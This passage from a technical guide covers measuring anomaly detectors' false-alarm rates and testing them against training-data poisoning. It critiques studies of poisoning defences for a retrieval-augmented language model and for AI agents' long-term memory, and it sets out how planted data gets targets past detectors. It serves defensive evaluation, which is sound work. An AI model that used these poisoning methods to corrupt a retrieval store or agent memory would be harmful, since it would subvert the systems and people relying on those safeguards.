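These records also let operators cap each source's share of the data. If 60 readings come from 12 independent sensors with five each, an attacker who controls one sensor controls 8.3% of the data. That is more than the 5.8% needed to get the easiest exploit past a detector that uses the mean, but less than the 12% needed with the median. The cap and the median together would therefore stop this attack on average, though neither would on its own. The margin is thin because the chance variation in the median of 60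 readings is about 0.054 radii, almost as much as the 0.058 the exploit requires. The cap also fails if one attacker can pose as several sources, which is easy on a public web server and much harder on a factory line.

Restricting write access keeps an attacker from changing the data after collection. The engineer can freeze the training set at the end of the trial and store a cryptographic checksum of it elsewhere to reveal any later change. These measures don't help if the sensor was already reporting false values, because the frozen record would preserve them.

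Another control is a clean reference set, which the engineer collects under supervision and stores separately. Koh and colleagues describe two ways to use one. A filter can measure each new example's distance only to the trusted examples, as Paudice and colleagues' detector does, so that planted copies cannot make one another look normal. Alternatively, the engineer can retrain with and without each new example and reject those that change the model too much. In a small dataset, a genuine reading at the edge of normal behaviour can change the model as much as a planted one, so this test would also reject useful data.

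A trusted reference set can be expensive to collect, and a filter that relies on one will reject normal behaviour missing from the set. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting too much good data. If a trial has few trusted examples, they are probably best used to set the threshold. If all 59 calibration examples are trustworthy, the engineer can set the threshold at their highest score without the risk that an attacker planted it, and the attacker has to poison the training set instead.

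A detector that keeps learning needs the same protection each time it retrains. Before adding new data to the training set, the engineer can hold them separately, check where they came from, and inspect the examples that a filter marks along with a few chosen at random. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which stops learning when false alarms rise, can run alongside this review. Keeping the previous version also lets the engineer compare both versions on the reference set and return to the old one if something looks wrong. However, the detector will keep raising false alarms about a new but healthy state until the engineer approves the data from it.

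## How should a feasibility study measure false alarms?

A feasibility study tests a detector for a limited time before deployment. To measure false alarms, the team should first find out how many an operator can investigate in a day, because that determines how much normal data the study needs.

A team has to define what counts as one false alarm before it can set a target rate. Suppose a pump produces one reading a minute and its operator has time for three false alarms a day. If every alarming reading needs its own investigation, the detector can flag 3 of the day's 1,440 normal readings, or 0.21%, and the team needs 1,437 independent normal readings to promise that rate with 95% confidence. But if a typical false alarm lasts 20 minutes and the operator investigates it once, the detector can flag 60 readings a day, or 4.2%, and the team needs only 71 independent normal readings.

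### Counting independent examples

The pump produces 1,440 readings a day, but they are far from independent. If one reading raises a false alarm, the next probably will too.

The effective sample size is the number of independent readings that would measure the false-alarm rate equally well. Suppose alarms one reading apart have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The variance of the measured rate is then larger than it would be for independent readings by a factor of 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so for a long recording

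effective sample size ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

If false alarms last 20 minutes on average, the correlation between the alarm states of consecutive one-minute readings (ρ) is about 0.95. A week of recording then contains 10,080 readings but has an effective sample size of about 258. If 420 of the readings raise alarms, the measured rate is 4.2%. A team that treated the readings as independent would report a 95% interval of 3.8% to 4.6%, but the correct interval is roughly 2% to 7%. Taking a reading every second would produce 604,800 readings, but the effective sample size would still be about 258 because neighbouring readings would be more strongly correlated.

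Correlation between readings from the same machine also reduces the effective sample size. With k machines, m readings from each and a correlation r between readings from the same machine, the effective sample size is km/[1 + (m − 1)r]. For five pumps with 200 readings each and r = 0.1, the 1,000 readings are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Taking more readings from the same five pumps can't raise this above k/r, or 50.

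Overlapping windows are an extreme case. A detector that examines 30 consecutive readings at a time can form 31 windows from 60 readings, but at most two that don't overlap each other.

The right unit depends on where the team wants its result to apply. It might be a day for one pump, but it is a pump for a fleet and a user for software that serves many people. None of these formulas accounts for conditions missing from the recording, such as summer weather when the team recorded only a week in March.

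### Later data and a frozen detector

The team should divide normal data by date to avoid the near-copies that a random split left in the SWaT benchmark. It should use the earliest part for fitting, the next for choosing the threshold and the latest for testing. If the company plans to use the detector at other sites, it should reserve one whole site for the test.

Even a detector with a proven false-alarm rate needs this test. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. The detector compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones in how widely their features spread and how they respond to added noise. It sets the threshold by pooling the two sets, reshuffling them many times and recording how large a difference arises by chance.

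This procedure limits false alarms as long as clean incoming images resemble the reference set. Zhou and colleagues note that harmless changes in the images may also trigger the detector if they affect the features it measures. A team that took its reference and test images on the same afternoon would not see those alarms.

The team should freeze the detector, including its threshold and any input scaling, before opening the test data. If they adjust anything after seeing the result, the test data have become training data, and they need new examples for a fair test.

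Comparing several detectors on the same test data causes a similar problem. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of raising no alarms on 60 normal examples. If a team tests ten such detectors and their alarms are independent, there is a 38% chance that at least one raises no alarms. The chance is smaller if the detectors tend to flag the same examples, but the best detector's measured rate still tends to be lower than its true rate.

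When the dataset is small, a detector chosen by its validation score can do much worse on new data. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* reports a simulation in which researchers chose among 14 detectors by their AUROC on validation data, then tested the winner on 40,960 new examples. With two features and 1,000 training examples, the winner's AUROC on new data ranged from 0.476 below its validation score to 0.016 above it. Only about five of those 1,000 examples were faulty, so the validation scores depended on very few anomalies. With 10,000 training examples, the range was 0.037 below to 0.013 above. XGBOD, a complex detector, had the best validation score in 28% of the trials with 1,000 training examples but was hardly ever the best on new data.

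### Reporting an exact interval

A study should report its count of false alarms with an interval that shows how far the true rate could be from the measured one. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is based on the binomial distribution. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the false alarm rate at which the team would have only a 5% chance of seeing that few alarms or fewer. The table gives this limit for 60 new normal examples that the team did not use to fit the detector or set its threshold. The last column applies the limit to a factory that inspects 200 good parts a day.

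| Alarms among 60 new normal examples | Measured rate | 95% upper limit | False alarms a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 10 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 15 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% | 20 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% | 25 |

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is a little higher than the one-sided limit. For no alarms in 60, the two-sided upper limit is 6.0%. Teams should state which kind of interval they report.

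Repeating the study with different divisions of the data shows how much the result depends on which examples the detector trained on. If the data come from several days, each division should keep each day's examples together. The team should report the range of results as well as the average, because the share of defects caught can vary widely between divisions, as it did in Deng's factory images. But 20 divisions that each test 20 of the same 60 examples produce 400 test results that are not independent, so a confidence interval calculated as if they were would be much too narrow.

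### A detector tested on its own training data

Two recent detectors for AI systems show why these details matter. The first protects a language model that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up stored text and adds it to its input. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that directs simulated military drones and ground robots. The model consults 60 policy rules, such as keeping at least one machine at every gate. After the researchers added one malicious rule, it reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands.

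Their defence checks each retrieved rule with two detectors and permanently deletes any rule that either one flags. They report that it caught all 24 malicious rules they had written and raised no false alarms on the 60 legitimate ones.

The researchers fitted the first detector, a one-class SVM, to those 60 legitimate rules and set its threshold from the rules' scores. They then counted false alarms on the same 60 rules, so their result doesn't measure how often the detector would flag new legitimate rules.

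The detector's settings suggest that it would wrongly flag a legitimate rule that was not in its training data. Each rule becomes a list of 768 numbers, each rescaled to have a variance of 1 across the 60 rules. The squared distance between two typical rules is then about 2 × 768 = 1,536. The kernel measures similarity as exp(−γ||x − y||²) with γ = 0.1, so two typical rules have a similarity of about e^(−154), which is practically zero. Even for a similarity of 0.01, the squared distance would have to fall to 46, about 3% of its typical value.

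Each rule therefore resembles only itself, as in the earlier example of a kernel that is too narrow. The SVM has in effect memorised the 60 rules and would flag almost any other text, malicious or legitimate, which would explain why it flagged every malicious rule.

The second detector measures the distance from a rule to the nearest stored rule in each of three categories. It flags rules that are about equally far from all three, because the malicious rules mixed vocabulary from every category. Under the paper's formula, a stored rule's nearest match in its own category is itself, at a distance of zero. A new legitimate rule would have no stored copy of itself to match, so its three distances would be more alike. The researchers also set the threshold in the gap between the 60 legitimate and 24 malicious rules, then tested the detector on those same rules.

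Solanki and colleagues also report one false alarm for the one-class SVM alone but none for the two detectors together. These results are inconsistent because the second detector can only add alarms, so the two tests must have used different settings.

If the 60 rules never change, stored checksums could recognise them and reject everything else without machine learning. A detector is useful only if operators add or edit rules, and then a false alarm could delete a valid instruction. A first test would leave out each rule in turn, refit both detectors to the other 59 and score the omitted rule. A better test would use new rules written by other people after the researchers had frozen the detectors. But even if 60 new rules produced no false alarms, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate would be 4.9%.

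### An error bound above 1

The second detector, *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), protects the long-term memory of AI agents, which store notes from one conversation to use in later ones. It checks each note before the agent stores it. A planted note has to resemble users' future queries, or the agent won't retrieve it. MEMSAD therefore measures how similar each note is to recent queries and rejects it if the similarity is more than two standard deviations above the average for normal notes.

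Gowda gives a formula for how far the measured false-alarm rate could be from F, the rate with a perfectly chosen threshold. With N calibration notes and n test notes, the probability of a difference greater than ε is at most

2·exp(−(nε²/2) / [F(1 − F) + ε/3]) + 2·exp(−Nε²/8).

The first term covers chance variation in the test, and the second covers error in the threshold. Gowda evaluates them for N = 200, n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and F = 0. With these values, the second term is 2e^(−Nε²/8) = 2e^(−0.0025) ≈ 1.995. Gowda gives 1.6, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Either value makes the bound uninformative, because a probability is never more than 1.

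The first term is also wrong, but in the other direction. Gowda gives 0.45, while the formula gives 2e^(−15), or less than one in a million. The test set was large enough, and the problem is entirely in the calibration term. Reducing that term to 5% would take about 295,000 calibration notes, while Gowda's main experiments used 50.

Gowda calls the bound loose and relies on an exact interval instead. MEMSAD raised no alarms on 1,000 normal notes, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0% to 0.4%. This is a much better approach because, once the threshold is fixed, the test measures that threshold's false-alarm rate directly, so the interval needs no formula for the calibration error.

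However, the interval covers only sampling error under that test's conditions. In another experiment, Gowda changed the calibration queries and measured how many normal notes MEMSAD rejected.

| Queries used for calibration | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Same subjects as the users' queries | 9.0% and 13.8% |
| Half from the same subjects | 37.0% |
| Random | 95.4% |
| Other subjects | 97.4% |

The first row has two values because Gowda ran the test separately for two attacks. Even these are far outside the interval of 0% to 0.4%. For one of the attacks, the AUROC was 0.914 with all four kinds of query, so a study that reported only AUROC would have missed the problem. The normal notes in the main experiments were also synthetic. A feasibility study would need notes from real users and would need to treat each user as the independent unit, since a thousand notes from one person show little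 about other people's notes.

### Would more normal data help?

A learning curve can help a team decide whether to collect more data. The team might fit the detector to 10, 20, 30 and 40 normal examples, using several random subsets of each size, and test every version on the same held-out examples.

The curve's shape depends on how the team sets the threshold. With a textbook threshold, the false-alarm rate should fall as the training set grows, as it did in the Mahalanobis calculation. If the team sets the threshold from held-out normal scores, the false-alarm rate stays close to its target at every training-set size. Extra training data then help the detector catch more anomalies at that rate, so the team also needs to plot the miss rate on any anomalies it has.

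Learning curves are noisy in small studies. With 20 test examples, an estimate of a 10% false-alarm rate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the curve couldn't reliably show an improvement from 10% to 5%.

The simulation of industrial faults gives a smoother curve, because the researchers could generate as much data as they liked. Healthy examples formed three clusters, and faulty ones lay on a sphere that passed between them. The researchers varied the numbers of healthy and faulty examples separately.

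Adding faulty examples made a significant difference, but adding healthy ones rarely did. With ten features, one-class detectors outperformed other methods when there were 30 or fewer faulty examples. When there were 40 or more, the best methods combined one-class scores with learning from the labelled faults. For a team with a few dozen recorded faults, finding ten more may help more than collecting thousands of healthy readings.

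Training on a larger amount of healthy data made the results more predictable, mainly by raising the worst ones. With ten features, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC ranged from 0.954 to 0.975 across simulations with 1,000 training examples, and from 0.969 to 0.974 with 10,000.

These results don't show that 60 healthy examples are enough, because the smallest training set had 1,000 and most of the improvement may come below that size. The comparison also used AUROC, which doesn't show how many healthy examples a team needs to set a threshold.

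Asulba, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) studied even larger training sets in *Impact of Training Set Size on Resource Usage of Machine Learning Models*. Their detector would run on a home internet gateway and monitor connected devices such as cameras and smart plugs. They had 1,071,516 normal network connections and a little over 500,000 from attacks. They trained four one-class detectors on five separate sets of 100,000 normal connections, then tested each trained detector on the same 375,031 normal connections and an equal number of attacks.

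The results varied little across the five training sets. All four detectors caught more than 96% of attacks. LOF caught one or two percentage points more than the others, but its false-alarm rate was almost 20%, 15 to 20 points higher than theirs. At that rate, a gateway that handles 1,000 normal connections a day would raise nearly 200 false alarms a day, though Asulba and colleagues call the rate low in their abstract.

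They also increased the training set from 100,000 to 600,000 connections. They describe the performance of the one-class SVM, the isolation forest and a Mahalanobis-type detector as consistent across these sizes. But the larger training sets raised the one-class SVM's time to classify a connection from about 7 to 41 microseconds.

A team with 60 examples can learn little from a curve that begins at 100,000 examples. Asulba and colleagues also kept each detector's settings the same at every training-set size to save time, so they advise caution about the detection and false-alarm rates. They had tuned those settings on data in which half the connections were attacks, which may have favoured detection over false alarms. Training and test connections came from the same collection of recordings, so the small differences between training sets don't show how the detectors would behave in a new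 home.

### Running silently beside the live system

In a silent trial, the frozen detector receives live data and records its alarms, but operators don't see them and the system doesn't respond to them. This tests the detector in real conditions without its mistakes interrupting work. Someone still has to investigate each alarm, preferably soon afterwards, while the cause can still be found. If nobody can tell whether an alarm was genuine, the team should report the false-alarm rate both with and without it.

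The detector should not learn during the trial. If it did, it would change while the team was measuring its false alarms, and the planted data discussed earlier could enter its training set.

The trial also shows whether false alarms come in bursts. Suppose a detector raises 28 false alarms in 14 days, or two a day on average. If the alarms were independent, the 95% interval would be 1.3 to 2.9 a day. But suppose 22 came on one day, during a cleaning cycle, and the other six on separate days. An interval based on the variation between days would then have an upper limit of about 5.3 a day, and even that is rough because it depends mostly on one day.

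The length of the trial matters more than the number of readings. If none of 14 independent days has a burst of false alarms, the true share of days with one could still be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 independent days without a burst. If the system has scheduled events, such as monthly maintenance or a seasonal change of product, the trial should include them or the team should state that it did not test them.

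The team should decide the length in advance. Stopping as soon as the false-alarm rate looks good enough favours a lucky early result.

### A plan for a team with 60 normal examples

Suppose a factory inspects 200 parts a day and can recheck ten wrongly flagged parts by hand, so its target false-alarm rate is 5%. The team has 60 photographs of good parts, each from a different day. The claims it can make about false alarms depend on how it uses the photographs.

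| Use of the 60 photographs | What the team can claim about new good parts |
|---|---|
| Fit the detector to all 60 and find no alarms among them | Nothing |
| Leave out each photograph in turn and find three alarms | An estimate of 5%, with no guaranteed limit |
| Fit to 30 and set the threshold at the highest score of the other 30 | At most 9.5%, with 95% confidence |
| Use a detector that needs no fitting and set the threshold at the highest score of all 60 | At most 4.9%, with 95% confidence |

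Only the last option meets the target, but it requires a detector that already works on this kind of part. Without one, the team could fit a simple detector with pretrained features to the 30 earliest photographs and calibrate it on the 30 latest. The team would expect about six false alarms a day on average, but could promise only that there would be no more than 19.

These limits are valid only if the photographs are independent. If the 60 photographs had come from six days, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.3 between photographs from the same day, the effective sample size would be about 16, and even the last option would support a limit of only about 17%.

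The team can't claim that the limit will hold on another production line, with a new camera, in another season or under a rare but harmless condition that doesn't appear in the 60 photographs. It also can't promise a miss rate.

In this case, collecting more data is clearly worthwhile. Another 29 photographs would bring the calibration set to 59, enough to support an upper bound of 5% on the false-alarm rate. Collecting them at one a day would take about a month.

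The team could then run the detector silently for 20 working days. If it averages six false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of four between days, the 95% upper limit on the average is about 7.5, so the detector meets the budget of ten, at least under the trial's conditions. If the average were nine, the upper limit would be 10.5, and the team would need a new trial of about 50 days to show that the detector is within budget, assuming the average and variation stayed the same. If the lower limit is above ten, a longer trial won't help, and the team has to change the detector or its threshold.

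Some false alarm targets require more data than a factory can collect. Checking a target of one false alarm in 10,000 parts would take about 30,000 independent photographs, or 82 years at one a day. The factory would have to accept more false alarms, add a second check that removes most of them, or stop the project. The team should also stop if the threshold that meets the target lets through defects the factory must catch, unless better features or more examples of defects can separate those defects from good parts.

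## How should a feasibility study test for poisoning?

A silent trial shows how often a detector raises false alarms on ordinary data, but not what happens if someone tampers with the training set. To find out, the team has to plant anomalies in a copy of its own data, refit the detector and count the errors. It also needs to know who could add data to the real training set, and how much. A detector that fails when an attacker supplies 10% of its training data may be safe if nobody can supply more than 1%, but it isn't safe if any visitor to a website can supply 20%.

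### Who can change the data

The team should start by listing everyone who can add, alter, label or delete training and calibration data. For a one-class detector, labelling means deciding that an example is normal. Deleting a pump's few cleaning-cycle readings can cause false alarms at every later cleaning.

The study should list each person's name and the largest number of examples they could control. The table gives such a list for a hypothetical trial with 60 training readings and 59 calibration readings from 12 sensors.

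| Who | What they can do | Training readings | Calibration readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can reach one sensor | Feed it false values | 5 (8%) | 5 (8%) |
| Technician who services three sensors | Feed them false values | 15 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| Supervisor who rules on doubtful readings | Label or delete readings | 6 (10%) | 4 (7%) |
| Engineer who exports the recordings | Add, alter, label or delete anything | 60 (100%) | 59 (100%) |

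If two people share a password or might work together, the team should add their shares. The engineer in the last row could replace the whole dataset, and no detector can withstand that, so a second person has to compare the exported file with the sensors' own records. Contamination tests help judge the risk from people with partial access, such as those in the first three rows.

The list should also cover the time before the trial. JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* describes "frontrunning poisoning", in which an attacker anticipates when an organisation will collect data and plants malicious examples beforehand. Anyone who knows when recording will start could do this to a trial.

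In its alert *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to adopt guidance on securing AI data that was published in May 2025. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists digital signatures, secure storage and tracking of where data came from among the recommended measures. These can reduce the shares in the table, but the team still has to test how many planted readings its detector can tolerate.

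The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says that a poisoning attacker may be able to control the test data. Someone with no access to the training data should therefore keep the test data. If a planted reading gets into the test set labeled "normal", a detector that has learned to accept it will appear to work correctly.

### Planting recorded anomalies

The simplest test adds randomly chosen anomalies to the training set, as a labelling mistake might. Ozbek and colleagues did this in their water-treatment benchmark, and most of their procedure also suits a small trial. They calculated the number of anomalies to add as a percentage of the clean training set, so their 10% level made up 9.1% of the final set. For a small dataset, reporting both the number of anomalies added and their final share is clearer. If an attacker can alter existing readings, the anomalies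 replace normal data, so altering six of 60 readings makes up 10% of the set and also removes six normal readings.

In a second test, the team should plant anomalies that resemble normal data. In the water-treatment benchmark, planting the attack readings closest to the normal mean often did less damage than planting randomly chosen ones when contamination was low. The researchers explain that a reading close to the overall mean may not be close to normal data by a particular detector's measure. The team should therefore also plant the anomalies that its own detector scores lowest. It should try the highest-scoring ones too, because planting the traces furthest from normal did the most damage to the one-class SVM that monitored system calls.

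With only a few recorded anomalies, the team can test every combination of a given size. Ten anomalies form 10 sets of one, 120 sets of three and 210 sets of six. A simple detector fitted to 60 examples takes a fraction of a second to refit, so testing all 340 sets is practical. For each set, the team should record whether the detector still flags the planted anomalies when they recur, and whether it still flags the others. The first result matters most if an attacker wants to get one particular attack past the detector.

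A larger collection requires random draws. Three draws, the number in the water-treatment benchmark, have only a 14% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of possible draws. With 59 draws, the chance is 95%. Ozbek and colleagues averaged the three draws for each condition before looking for the worst result, so individual draws may have done more damage than they report. A trial should report the mean, the worst draw, and the anomalies that the detector missed in the worst draw.

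The team also shouldn't choose a detector's settings using the same kind of contamination it will test with. Ozbek and colleagues chose the settings of their two autoencoders partly by how well they performed with 10% of the similar-looking contamination. This may have made those two detectors look more resistant to it than they otherwise would have.

To test for extra false alarms, the team can delete the readings from a rare state or plant readings close to the mean. With alarm limits at 1.96 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, planting six readings at the mean of 60 normal ones narrows the limits by about 5% and raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.2%. A test on 60 new readings can't detect an increase that small, so calculating it is more useful here than trying to measure it.

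### Calculating the worst case

A skilled attacker would design the planted data instead of using whatever anomalies the team happened to record. Kloft and Laskov set out four steps for estimating what such an attacker could achieve:

1. Define how the detector learns, what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows.
2. Set limits on the attack, such as the share of the data or the number of false alarms it may cause.
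3. Find the best attack within those limits.
4. Calculate how much the attacker gains from it.

Their critical fractions for the centroid detector came from this kind of analysis. Bhargava's doctoral dissertation, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (2019), makes similar estimates for DBSCAN, LOF and the one-class SVM. In *Poisoning Attacks against Anomaly Detection Techniques* (2019), Bhargava and Clifton call the expected minimum number of planted points "a necessary step in risk analysis".

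DBSCAN, described earlier as a filter, can also be used as a detector that accepts any point within a distance ε of a core point (one with at least M neighbours). An attacker can therefore get a target point accepted by planting a chain of core points from the edge of the normal data to the target. Bhargava calculates that each group of M planted points covers a distance of 2ε, so crossing a gap of length g takes M × g/(2ε) points, with g/(2ε) rounded up. If M = 5 and the gap is 3ε, the attacker needs ten points.

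For LOF with k neighbours, an attacker can give the target a dense neighbourhood by planting k points close to it, so the attack needs at most k points, whatever the size of the training set.

For the one-class SVM, the worst case is about νn, the largest number of training points that may lie outside the boundary. If the attacker plants more outlying points than that, the boundary has to move outwards to include some of them.

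Bhargava then subtracted the number of normal examples that should already lie near the target, assuming distances follow a bell curve. To check the estimates, Bhargava took samples of 700 normal examples from five datasets, which included network traffic, card payments and thyroid tests. The attacks had ten targets for each of nine kinds of anomaly. The table compares the worst cases with the average number of points the attacks needed.

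| Detector | Worst-case number of planted points | Value in the tests | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | M × g/(2ε), with g/(2ε) rounded up | 30 or more | about 42 (6%) |
| LOF | k | 20 | 7.6 (1.1%) |
| One-class SVM, Gaussian kernel | νn | 7 to 14 | 4 (0.6%) |

The dissertation gives LOF's share as 1.4%, but 7.6 is 1.1% of 700. Averaged over three kernels, the one-class SVM's share was 0.76%.

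An attacker who plants the worst-case number of points will succeed, but fewer may also work. A team shouldn't assume that LOF with 20 neighbours is safe against 19 planted points, since the attacks needed fewer than eight on average.

The percentages don't carry over to a smaller training set either. For example, 1.1% of a 60-point set is less than one point, but LOF's worst case still depends on the number of neighbours. A team should therefore put its own settings into the formulas.

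The DBSCAN estimate also assumes that someone monitors the number of clusters. An attacker could create a new cluster by planting about M points around the target, but Bhargava excluded this attack as easy to detect. If nobody checks for new clusters, then in the worst case the attacker needs only about M points, however far the target is from the normal data.

Planted points designed for one detector often failed against another. Points designed for DBSCAN also got all ten targets past LOF for seven of the nine kinds of anomaly, but never got more than two of the ten past the one-class SVM. Points designed for LOF almost never worked on DBSCAN. A team comparing several detectors should therefore design planted points for each one. Otherwise, a detector can seem robust only because the attack was designed for another.

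### An example with 60 training readings

Suppose a team has 60 normal training readings and tests the effect of adding 1, 3 and 6 planted ones. For the centroid detector, the team places the planted readings on the boundary, in the direction of the target. For the other two detectors, it plants copies of the target.

| Planted readings | Share of the final set | Shift of the centroid | Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | One-class SVM, ν = 5% |
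|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.016 radii | Test needed | Test needed |
| 3 | 4.8% | 0.048 radii | Test needed | Test needed |
| 6 | 9.1% | 0.091 radii | Target accepted | Target accepted |

Six planted readings would be enough to get Kloft and Laskov's easiest exploit, which lies 0.058 radii outside the boundary, past the centroid detector, but not their hardest, which lies 0.179 radii outside. Five planted copies of the target are enough to get it past the nearest-neighbour detector, because they reduce the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour to zero.

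Four copies of the target are enough to make the one-class SVM accept it. The training set then has 64 readings, and at most 5% of them, or three, may lie outside the boundary. The copies all have the same score, so if one were outside, all four would be, which is more than the limit allows. The SVM therefore accepts the copies and the target. This holds for any kernel, as long as the team uses the SVM's own boundary and not a separate threshold.

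"Test needed" means this calculation doesn't settle the question. Three copies may also be enough for the SVM, depending on the other readings. To find out, the team can plant 1, 3 and 6 copies of each of its ten recorded anomalies in turn, which takes only 30 refits. A more thorough test would also try readings between the normal data and the target.

### Contaminating the calibration set as well

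These tests should first contaminate only the training set and then the training and calibration sets together. The first round shows how much the planted readings change the scores, and the second shows what happens if they also affect the threshold.

A study that runs only the first round, as Ozbek and colleagues did, can miss the easiest attack on a small trial. If the threshold is the highest of 59 calibration scores, an attacker can get the target accepted by putting one copy of it in the calibration set. This works with any detector, even if the training set is clean.

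A planted reading can easily end up in the calibration set. If a team pools its data and splits them at random into two roughly equal parts, a single planted reading has about a 50% chance of landing there. The chance that at least one lands there is about 88% with three planted readings and about 98% with six. Splitting the data by date removes this randomness, but an attacker who is active throughout the trial will still affect both sets.

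A contaminated calibration set tends to reduce false alarms, so the detector may seem to have improved. When Bhargava poisoned the training set in the DBSCAN tests with port scans as the targets, the false-alarm rate similarly fell from 1.7% to 0.3%. According to NIST, attacks meant to make a model unusable generally show up in standard performance measures, while targeted attacks affect only a few examples. The team should therefore report the result for each anomaly as well as the overall rates.

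### What ten test anomalies can settle

Recall is the share of anomalies a detector catches. If a contaminated detector catches all ten test anomalies, the 95% lower limit on its recall is only 74%, because a detector with 74% recall would still catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). If it catches eight of the ten, the lower limit falls to 49%. To support a recall of at least 90% with no misses, the detector would have to catch 29 out of 29.

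If the team plants an anomaly in the training data, it can't also use that anomaly to test whether the detector catches ones it hasn't seen. A team that plants three of its ten anomalies has seven left for testing, and catching all seven shows only that recall is at least 65%, with 95% confidence. If it plants six, catching the other four shows only that recall is at least 47%. Testing every combination of planted anomalies shows which ones are most harmful, but it doesn't raise these lower bounds, because the results all come from the same ten anomalies.

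Comparing the same anomalies before and after contamination helps a little. If contamination had no real tendency to cause misses, each change in the detector's result would be equally likely to go either way. If four results changed, all four would go from caught to missed 6% of the time by chance, and if five changed, all five would do so 3% of the time. The team would therefore need at least five of the ten anomalies to go from caught to missed before it could conclude, at the usual 5% level, that contamination reduces recall in general.

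All these limits depend on the ten anomalies being a random sample of future ones, but an attacker won't choose at random. If none of the ten targets gets past the detector after three copies, up to 26% of similar targets might still get past it, and an attacker would look for one of those.

### Why passing the tests doesn't prove security

Kloft and Laskov argue that security guarantees "cannot be established experimentally", because security depends on events that could happen, and experiments measure what happens on average. An attack that no one has tried may still succeed.

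In Bhargava's tests of the one-class SVM on one collection of network traffic, the attack from *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* got only one of ten targets accepted. Bhargava's own attack got all ten accepted, with an average of 5.9 planted points. The older attack's poor result isn't surprising, because it was meant to increase the detector's overall error. But a team that had tried only that attack would have thought the detector fairly secure.

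Artificial anomalies can also make a test too easy. Paudice and colleagues found that a simple filter could remove the points produced by the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers, because nothing in the method required those points to look like genuine data. Koh and colleagues later got past such filters by designing the planted points to evade them. If a team adds a filter to its detector, it should therefore test the two together with planted data designed to pass the filter. NIST gives similar advice about defences against altered inputs, citing researchers who defeated 13 such defences with attacks designed for each one.

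The trial's own data may contain planted readings. If an attacker has supplied 1% of the readings from which the team draws its 60, the training set has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. If the set already held two copies of an exploit, the attacker would need only two more to reach the four that are certain to work against the SVM in the example. The team wouldn't notice unless that exploit were among its ten test anomalies. The reliability of the "clean" result therefore depends on how well the team has checked where its data came from.

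These objections apply to a detector that passes the test. A failure is much more informative, because one successful attack is enough to show that the detector is vulnerable. If three planted readings make it accept a failing bearing, the team doesn't need a confidence interval to know that the weakness exists. The team can also find this out in an afternoon, before anyone relies on the detector.

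A failure should count against the design only if it could realistically happen. Six identical photographs of a scratched part might defeat an image detector, but someone who looks at all 60 training images before each refit would notice them. The team should therefore check each failure against its list of who can change the data.

### Rules to fix before testing

The team should write down its decision rules before it sees any results, since it's easy to explain away a failure afterwards. The rules compare the smallest number of planted examples that broke the detector, in any test or calculation, with the largest number that someone with partial access could supply. They also need to define "broke", for example as accepting any anomaly that the owner has said the detector must catch, or exceeding the false-alarm budget.

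The comparison should use shares of the data for the centroid detector and counts of data points for a nearest-neighbour detector or LOF. If the centroid detector keeps learning, the shares should be estimated for the quietest period.

The team also needs a safety margin for attacks better than its own. Bhargava's simpler attack on a one-class SVM with a linear kernel needed an average of 9.9 planted points, while the stronger one needed 3.4. A team that had tried only the simpler attack would have overestimated the number of points an attacker needs by a factor of nearly three. A safety factor of three is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it rests on a single comparison.

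| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The detector meets its targets on clean data, and nobody with partial access can supply a third of the smallest number that broke it | Go ahead, and repeat the tests if the detector or the access changes |
| Someone can supply that many, but the owner can limit their access | Restrict access, check that the restriction works, and compare again |
| Someone whose access the owner can't limit can supply that many | Abandon this design |
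| The detector misses its targets on clean data | Abandon this design or collect more data before testing for poisoning |

In the example, four copies of the target are certain to get past the one-class SVM. With a margin of three, nobody with partial access should be able to supply more than one training reading. Anyone who can reach a single sensor controls five readings, so the team would have to restrict access, for example by locking the sensors and having a second person witness each recording.

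The calibration set needs a stricter limit. One planted reading is enough to break the detector, so nobody with only partial access should be able to supply any calibration readings. If the team used the third-highest of 124 scores instead, an attacker would need to plant three copies of the target, but a margin of three would still allow no planted readings. In practice, the calibration readings have to come from a supervised recording.

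A public web server would fall under the third rule if its detector learned from every request it accepted, because the owner can't stop strangers from sending requests. The owner could still use a detector with a frozen training set, but would have to test it as a separate design and measure how quickly its false alarms increase as ordinary traffic changes.
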